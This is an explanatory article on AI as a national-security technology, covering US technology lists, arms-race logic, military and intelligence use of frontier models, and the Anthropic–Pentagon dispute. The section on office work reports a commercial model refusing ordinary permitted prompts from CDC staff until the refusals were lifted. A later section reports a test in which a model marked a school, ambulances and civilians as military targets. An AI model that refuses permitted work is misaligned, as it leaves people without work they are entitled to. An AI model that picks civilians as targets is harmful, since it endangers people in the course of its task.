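# AI as a national-security technology and the argument over racing to lead it

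## What it means to call a technology strategic

A strategic technology is one that a government treats as affecting national power or security as well as commerce. Governments treated nuclear fission and rocketry this way in the twentieth century. Since the late 2010s, the United States, China and several European governments have treated artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, often along with biotechnology and quantum technology, and many American officials describe leadership in AI as a race that one country will win. Supporters of this view want their own country to lead, or at least not to depend on a rival. Critics reply that talk of a race pushes governments and firms to race, and leaves too little room for agreement on safety. Both sides use the central terms loosely, especially "race".

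### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The US government's definition has changed as the frontier has moved. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, the Biden administration defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In an executive order the same month, he also created a classified benchmarking process, which ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal affairs, says is used to decide when a system is a "covered frontier model". Outsiders can therefore no longer tell from published test scores alone which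 models the government puts in that category.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank's own engineers can find the same flaws for an intruder. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model". According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), be useful in many contexts, and perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well, even if the version on sale did not. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that Trump cancelled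 Biden's AI policies when he returned to office in 2025, but the idea of dual use is much older than the order and is still in use.

Economists use another term, general-purpose technology, for an invention like the steam engine or electricity that has uses across nearly the whole economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. Its benefits come mostly through diffusion, meaning its spread through an economy or to other countries. A missile-guidance component, for example, can be dual-use without being general-purpose. AI is arguably both, and some of the disagreement about racing arises because some people liken it to electricity and others to the atomic bomb.

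Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached either level, which makes it hard to treat either one as the finish line of a race.

In September 2026 Trump made the word "superintelligence" harder to use precisely by ordering the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, points to the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That would seem to include a spam filter. Researchers reserve the word for machines that outdo people at every conceivable task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump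 tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warned of confusion for that reason. Compliance was patchy at first, and Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, pointed out that the White House itself was still using "AI" in October. By mid-November the Secretary of Homeland Security was correcting a reporter's "AI" to "SI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. When Trump calls the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he is therefore talking about AI in general, not claiming that anyone has built a machine beyond human ability.

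### How a technology gets onto the American list

The United States keeps an official list of "critical and emerging technologies", first published in October 2020 as an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*. It covered technologies that the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security and foreign policy, judged critical or potentially critical to the country's military, intelligence or economic advantage. Departments and agencies told NSC staff which fields were priorities for their own missions, and the resulting list had 20 headings. These included AI, biotechnologies, quantum information science and semiconductors, as well as agricultural technologies, aero-engines and public health. In its announcement, the White House justified the exercise by accusing countries like China and Russia of stealing technology, coercing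 companies and diverting civilian inventions to their armed forces.

Although the 2020 strategy talked of world leadership, the White House conceded in it that the country could not lead in every aspect of every field. It proposed to lead in the highest-priority areas, work as a peer with allies in other high-priority areas, and manage the risks in the rest. But the annex lists the 20 areas alphabetically and does not sort them into those three groups, so an official could not tell from it whether AI ranked above aero-engines.

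Later editions came from a more formal procedure. The National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across government, set up a subcommittee to compile them, with experts from 18 departments, agencies and offices. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) guided the discussion in coordination with the NSC. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), released in February 2024, lists 18 areas with subfields under each. The Council told readers not to treat it as a priority list for policy or funding.

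The current edition dates from August 2026 and forms an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Congress requires such a strategy: under the CHIPS and Science Act, the director of OSTP must submit one after each National Security Strategy, the president's general statement of security policy. No administration had published a document with this title since 1995, according to Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*. The list now has 14 areas:

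- advanced manufacturing and materials
- AI and autonomy
- biotechnology
- communications and networking
- directed energy (lasers and similar weapons)
- future computing technologies
- hypersonics and advanced missiles
- information management and cybersecurity
- nuclear energy
- positioning, navigation and timing
- quantum information technologies
- semiconductors and microelectronics
- sensing and signature management
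- space technologies

Much of the drop from 18 entries to 14 comes from reorganization. Materials now share an entry with manufacturing, and autonomous systems share one with AI. Human-machine interfaces no longer have their own entry, though brain-computer interfaces remain under computing and neurotechnologies under biotechnology. Other changes seem to reflect policy. Gas turbine engines are gone, and "clean energy generation and storage", which included renewables and batteries in 2024, has been narrowed to nuclear energy. The 2024 AI subfields included technologies for improving "AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use". The word "safety" no longer appears in the AI entry, where the nearest equivalents are "interpretability and control" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model) and "adversarial robustness and AI security".

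The 2024 edition carried a warning against reading the list as a set of priorities, but the White House now tells agencies to give "a dedicated focus" to American leadership in all 14 areas. It also singles out AI, biotechnology and quantum information as potentially transformative fields with uncertain consequences for security. OSTP and the NSC are to coordinate more detailed plans for each technology, but the trade publication MeriTalk observed that the strategy has no deadline for them.

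### What a place on the list changes

Calling a technology strategic most directly affects its funding. For early- and mid-stage development, the White House wants agencies to form partnerships with private firms and to favour the listed areas. For later stages, it wants them to rely on private investment, with the government often acting as a customer. It wants public funds to go mainly where companies have little reason to spend their own.

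A place on the list does not by itself restrict anyone. Stony Brook University's *Critical & Emerging Technologies*, a guide for its researchers, says that work in a listed field is not for that reason prohibited, classified or subject to export control. A physicist there who builds quantum sensors may well be free to publish everything. But if she takes on a partner on a US restricted-party list or accepts foreign funding, the university's research-security office will want to look at the project, and its subject will be one factor among several.

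Export controls are rules requiring a licence to sell chips, equipment or models to certain countries or buyers. They have their own legal framework, which Congress created in August 2018 in a law that the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) places within a larger reform of foreign-investment screening. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president must maintain a regular interagency process to identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". That is a stricter test than the one for the White House list, which can include a technology merely because it may become important. A division of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does the analysis. According to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*,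 its staff ask how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, and whether buyers could get it elsewhere. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires officials to consider how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States. An exporter that loses its foreign customers may have less to spend on research, so the control could erode the lead it is meant to protect.

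The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks. In its 2026 strategy, the White House asks CFIUS to consider American technology leadership and says it will seek, in consultation with Congress, to widen the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies. A Treasury programme, which Congress put into statute in 2025, also restricts American investment abroad in areas including AI, quantum information systems, semiconductors, supercomputers and hypersonics. These all fall within the 14 areas, but the restrictions rest on the programme's own legal authority, not on the list.

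### Three things that "race" can mean

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by claiming that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and promises the winner human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This race combines at least three contests with different rules.

In an arms race, rivals build up arms against each other. A race can start even if neither side wants a war, because a security dilemma is enough to cause one. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe, so both arm. Suppose state A trains a model to find and repair flaws in the software of its own power grid. The same model could find flaws in state B's grid. B's analysts can see what the model can do but not how A intends to use it, so B trains a model as well, and A takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

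Suspicion alone can lead two states, A and B, to build a technology even when both would prefer that neither did. Suppose each state scores 3 if both hold back, 2 if it alone builds, 1 if both build and 0 if only its rival builds. If A thinks B will build with probability *p*, A's expected score is 3(1 − *p*) if it holds back and 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*, if it builds. A therefore expects to do better by building whenever *p* is above one half. Other scores would shift that threshold, but with any scores in this order, enough mistrust will lead a state that prefers mutual restraint to build anyway. Dual-use technology makes the mistrust harder to reduce, since the same model may serve both defense and offense.

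A state is winning an arms race only while it keeps a lead large enough to deter or defeat its rival, and the rival's next move may erase that lead. Much of the 2026 strategy follows this logic. The White House hopes, for instance, that American strike weapons will drive competitors to spend more on costly air and missile defences, and it wants to avoid contests in which an adversary can answer an American move cheaply. It also accepts that restraint is sometimes worthwhile, and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons as precedents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

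In a race to a finish line, the first to arrive wins for good. The finish line is usually taken to be AGI or superintelligence, and the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals lastingly. If such a line exists, a country that crosses it a month ahead wins as completely as one that crosses it ten years ahead, and second place is worth very little. If it does not exist, being a month ahead gives a country only a month's head start.

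In the mildest sense, a technology is strategic when it matters to economic competition. Countries compete for markets, talent and investment, but one country's gain need not be another's loss. A country that comes second, or that invented nothing, can still grow richer by using the technology well.

| Sense of "race" | What would count as winning | Can a rival gain too? |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | A military margin that deters or could defeat the rival, renewed for as long as the rivalry lasts | Rarely; both may end up poorer and less safe |
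| Race to a finish line | Reaching the decisive capability first, so that nobody can catch up | No |
| Economic competition | Higher productivity and incomes, or a larger share of world markets | Yes |

Whether a policy looks wise can depend on which of these meanings is assumed. Selling a rival last year's chips is ordinary business in an economic competition, a calculated risk in an arms race, and possibly a fatal mistake in a race whose finish line is close. People who agree on every fact about the chips may still disagree about the sale because they have different meanings in mind.

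### Timeline

- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes a national AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **March 2021:** The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, concludes that the country is not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
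- **July 2025:** Trump releases the AI Action Plan, a programme for winning what it calls the AI race.
- **September 2026:** The United States and China agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expects to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports.

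## How governments use frontier AI for defence, intelligence and cyber security

American defence and intelligence agencies have used commercial frontier models since 2024. When Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026, he told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Agencies rarely describe how they use it, and much of what outsiders know comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed against the Pentagon in March 2026. The court papers describe contracts, permitted uses and technical arrangements that would normally have stayed private. They give a fairly detailed picture of Anthropic's work, but not of its competitors'.

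### Intelligence, office work and military operations

Anthropic offers national-security customers a separate set of models called Claude Gov. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed as undisputed that the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. By January 2026 the terms, which are less strict than Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, let the Pentagon use the models for foreign intelligence analysis, some kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models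 on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

There are no public figures on how many analysts use the models or how often the analysis is wrong. Anthropic may not know either, because it cannot see what Pentagon users type. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but the company has no access to the scores.

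Government use of Claude for office work extended well beyond the armed forces. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products six months later, their responses showed roughly where the models were in use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Office of Personnel Management and NASA cut off at least some access within days. It is harder to establish how many officials had used Claude and for what. An earlier episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why agencies want a special version. The commercial model refused some prompts from staff there, and Anthropic had to work with the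 government and its partners to get the refusals lifted.

The public record is thinnest on planning and targeting. In an April 2026 order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 in connection with "various military operations". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports linking its technology to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Neither account makes clear what Claude did. It could have translated intercepted messages, drafted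 orders or ranked buildings to strike, and a mistake in ranking targets would be far more dangerous than one in translation.

The Pentagon has been replacing Claude since then. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials also described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

### How a commercial model became a security asset

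On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use a new model, Mythos, for defensive cyber security. It limited the preview to pilot participants, and it briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model.

Anthropic argues that engineers who check code one service at a time tend to miss flaws that appear only when services connect. Several weaknesses that look minor separately may together let an intruder steal data or shut down a critical service. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reported early results from the pilot in *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Claude Mythos Preview to review eight live systems, with code in 138 repositories, in 12 days. The firm says a review of that size used to take a larger team several months. Some participants reported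 at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

The second number is impressive but hard to interpret. Participants counted their own vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been repaired. A flaw on a forgotten test server counts the same as one in a power grid's control software. A long list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, because anyone who steals it can use it to break in. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck. The model can draft a repair, but people who know the system still have to confirm the flaw, decide what to fix first and approve the change.

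Officials were interested in Mythos at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the model with senior White House staff on 17 April. According to news reports from about that time, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' access and the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic-espionage service, was starting to deploy the model. By December, public-sector security teams that passed Anthropic's checks could use a later version, Mythos 5.2, on AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for government work. unwire.hk reports that approved customers can use it there for work covered by American arms-export rules.

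All this time, the Pentagon formally treated Anthropic as a national-security risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. His distinction has some logic, since a tool for finding flaws does not have to be present on a battlefield. But it also means the government was relying on Anthropic's work to secure sensitive software while arguing in court that the company could not be trusted to supply software.

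American companies also provide this kind of help abroad. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the United States, the NSA runs voluntary tests of models under Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cyber security. Governments disclose much less about cyber attack than about defence. Claude Gov's terms permitted offensive cyber operations, but what agencies did with that permission is secret.

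### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's terms for using Claude had always contained both, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not previously seen them as a security problem.

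On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. One heading promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The Pentagon grew suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

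Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive contracts. Or it might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

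Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. As worded, this applied even to a shipbuilder that used Claude only for payroll. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. In early March Hegseth made two formal designations under different laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new draft contract language.

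Anthropic went to two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive jurisdiction over cases under one of the laws. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains much of the split between the rulings.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
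| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation in March and set it aside in August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. The evidence before her contradicted a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down.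 To change anything, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone relies on it. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's view that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

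The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with future versions of the model. In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic decides through training what each one will refuse to do. He read the 2018 law to mean that such training "manipulates" the product even if the company means well. The test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's technical findings are compatible with this, because even if Anthropic cannot switch off the Claude that the Pentagon already has, it may still be free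 to build a successor that refuses more.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", listed alongside sabotage and malicious code, implies deception, and that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms is not being deceptive. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning seems justified, since the majority's test would cover any company that trains a model to refuse something the Pentagon wants.

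The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies remain free to use Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The same day, Michael told CNBC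 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control and reliability in combat. Voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws binding them, but they don't elect Anthropic. A private veto could also fail a commander during an attack. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call it in real time to seek permission for any exception to a red line. An officer facing incoming missiles would hardly have time to make that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a calmer version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objects to a supplier that the military cannot do without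 keeping control over lawful uses, because nobody planning an operation can then be sure what the tool will do.

Anthropic says that it was describing the limits of its product and never claimed a say in operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and where they fail, and that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. His argument about surveillance does not depend on Claude making mistakes. He wrote that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that no human staff could piece together, but a model could do it in an afternoon. "All lawful uses" would then permit something that Congress had never considered. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which weakens the charge that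 he wanted a veto. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, but found that punishing Anthropic was unlawful.

The two sides may since have moved further apart. In September RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) said Anthropic had permitted weapons development. In November Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and "battlefield management applications". Rules that Anthropic announced on 8 October may explain the difference. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes them as barring the use of Claude to build software for targeting or fire control. It is unclear whether they apply to government customers.

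OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast. If so, the Pentagon has accepted limits much like those it expelled Anthropic over, unless the wording leaves the department the final say. Amodei took that view in an internal memorandum, where he dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

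OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. A statute has advantages over either side's position because elected representatives would write it and it would bind every supplier. Until Congress passes one, a contract for all lawful uses permits any use that lawmakers have not yet prohibited.

### Whether the language of a race lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that neither companies nor hurried officials should decide how much risk is acceptable. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should estimate how often a system will fail and how many people it will harm, while the public, through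 its representatives, should decide how much of that harm to tolerate in exchange for the benefits. For nuclear power, he recommended limiting the risk to what people ordinarily accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He developed these ideas during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why rivalry with China should excuse AI from similar limits.

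Safety engineers turn such limits into requirements for equipment. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels", which specify how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The loosest level allows failure on 1 to 10 per cent of demands, and the strictest on 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. A function with failure probability *p* reduces the risk by a factor of 1/*p*, so one that fails once in 1,000 demands makes the hazard a thousand times less likely to cause harm.

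Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers test a model's general capabilities, try to provoke harmful answers from it, and then describe the results as evidence of safety without fixing a tolerable failure rate for any particular job. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design for specific conditions, rather than "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an arms race makes the looser approach seem acceptable, because delay then looks more dangerous than error. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose models for defence. Its work ended in the creation of a "rapid capabilities cell" for quick experiments with users. They criticize Britain's AI Security Institute for a similar approach. They also cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who advised against using commercial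 models in operations because of their security vulnerabilities.

A test from November 2026 supports their point about specific jobs. Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, asked commercial models to identify military targets in satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school in February, killing more than 150 people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never marked it, NDTV reports. In computer-generated battle scenes, Opus 5.5 also marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". The commercial models lacked the checks that a military system would presumably have, and the results are not evidence that AI played any part in the strike. But they support Amodei's warning about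 reliability. An official also could not have predicted the gap between the two companies' models from their general test scores.

Human review would catch some of these errors. Suppose a model picks a wrong target in one response out of ten, and the officer checking it misses one in ten of those mistakes. One response in a hundred then leads to a wrong target. If tired officers miss half the mistakes, the figure rises to one in twenty. The system's safety therefore depends on the reviewer as much as on the model, and testing the model alone cannot establish it.

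It is harder to show that talk of an AI race causes the lower standards. Khlaaf and West point to politicians and companies that invoke China while demanding speed, but officials may want speed for other reasons, such as a war in progress. The "any lawful use" rule of January 2026 is consistent with their prediction but does not prove it, because a ministry could permit every lawful use and still test each one strictly. In 2025 they also called AI's military capabilities largely unsubstantiated. The Mythos results, despite gaps in the figures, make that claim difficult to maintain for cyber defence.

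Officials who want faster adoption reply that waiting is dangerous too. Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Khlaaf and West, put this crudely when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A better argument is that if certification takes two years, the armed forces go without the tool for that time, and people may die because an analyst misses a warning or an enemy finds a hole in a network first. A threshold based only on the new system's mistakes leaves those deaths out. Katsas accepted part of this reasoning when he wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

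The disagreement is largely about what to compare AI with. Advocates of speed compare a model with the people and software already doing the job. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in ways that differ from human error and are harder to predict. Their objection is strongest in targeting, because nobody can undo a strike. It is weaker in code review, where a false alarm may waste an hour of an engineer's time, someone checks each repair before it goes in, and delay gives attackers more time to find the same flaws. A defence ministry could reasonably adopt AI quickly for code review and still refuse to use it for targeting until its failure rate falls to a fixed limit.

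## The American case for leading in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology

A defence ministry can use good AI models even if its country didn't build the best ones. Anyone who argues that the United States must lead therefore has to show why using the technology well would not be enough. American officials and advisers have tried to show this in public documents since 2021, under presidents of both parties, and they usually extend the argument to biotechnology and quantum technology.

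The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and former officials, gave the fullest early version of this case in March 2021. The commission warned in its *Final Report* that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It also argued that advances in AI build on one another, which gives whoever moves first a significant advantage. Yet the commission did not want a complete break with China, and thought the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology, as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

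In November 2024, another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went much further. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, MeriTalk reported. The original Manhattan Project secretly built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project national priority. The commissioners judged that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

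The White House promised in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had rejected that comparison, arguing that AI is not a single breakthrough.

The administration has also been inconsistent about how far ahead it wants to be. The Action Plan's goal is "global dominance" in AI. Four months later, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) rejected American "global domination" as an "ill-fated concept" and pledged to stop anyone else from achieving it. These aims don't strictly conflict, since a country might want to dominate AI without wanting to dominate the world. But dominating AI requires a wide lead, while preventing Chinese dominance may require only keeping up.

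### Advantage on the battlefield

NSCAI argued that AI-enabled cyber attacks, drone swarms or missiles would move too fast for human operators to keep up without help from machines. If a hundred drones arrive within a minute, an officer who needs ten seconds to judge each one will get through only six in that time. The White House also calls American economic and technological preeminence the surest long-term way to prevent a large-scale war. This is an argument from deterrence, since a rival that expects to lose has less reason to attack.

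In its National Security Science and Technology Strategy of August 2026, the White House set a more modest goal for AI than talk of dominance suggests. It wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI, which it describes as evolving rapidly. It also does not want to copy every weapon that a rival builds, and prefers to defend against an offensive system where American technology already makes that cheaper.

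The argument assumes that better laboratories lead to better-equipped forces and that the rival cannot cheaply cancel the advantage. American experience so far casts doubt on the first assumption. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they set 2025 as the deadline for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready", and they called the shortage of skilled people the greatest single obstacle.

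In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived online by AGORA, the White House was still urging the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. It said slow adoption, especially in large organizations, was holding back AI's benefits more than any lack of models. It asked the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to compare their own use of AI regularly with that of rival states. It also conceded that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake. A country with slightly weaker models could gain the military advantage if its forces learned to use them sooner and tested them better.

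### Protection against surprise

Much of the 2026 strategy concerns technologies that the White House thinks may change the military balance, though it cannot say how or when. It reasons that agencies cannot build a specific defence against an unknown threat. A country at the front of the field is more likely to learn early what has become possible, so the White House concludes that the United States should lead in these technologies to reduce the risk that "a breakthrough catches the United States by surprise".

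American officials give a reason for leading in each of three fields they call potentially transformative. AGI, or even progress towards it, could bring fundamentally new threats and opportunities. An adversary could engineer biological weapons unlike any that defenders have prepared for. A quantum breakthrough could profoundly affect sensing, communications, computing and information security. Officials place this argument under "resilience", alongside backup systems and secure supply chains, because they treat leadership as a kind of insurance. They write that becoming resilient to technological change "cannot mean halting technological progress".

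The argument for leading has some merit. The Action Plan notes that while the United States leads, the dangerous capabilities of American frontier models are probably ones that adversaries will soon have. It calls for government experts to test whether those models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Leading can give officials early warning, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. Because an American company built the model, American officials heard what it could do before anyone outside the company had used it. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, those officials might have found out from a cyber intrusion.

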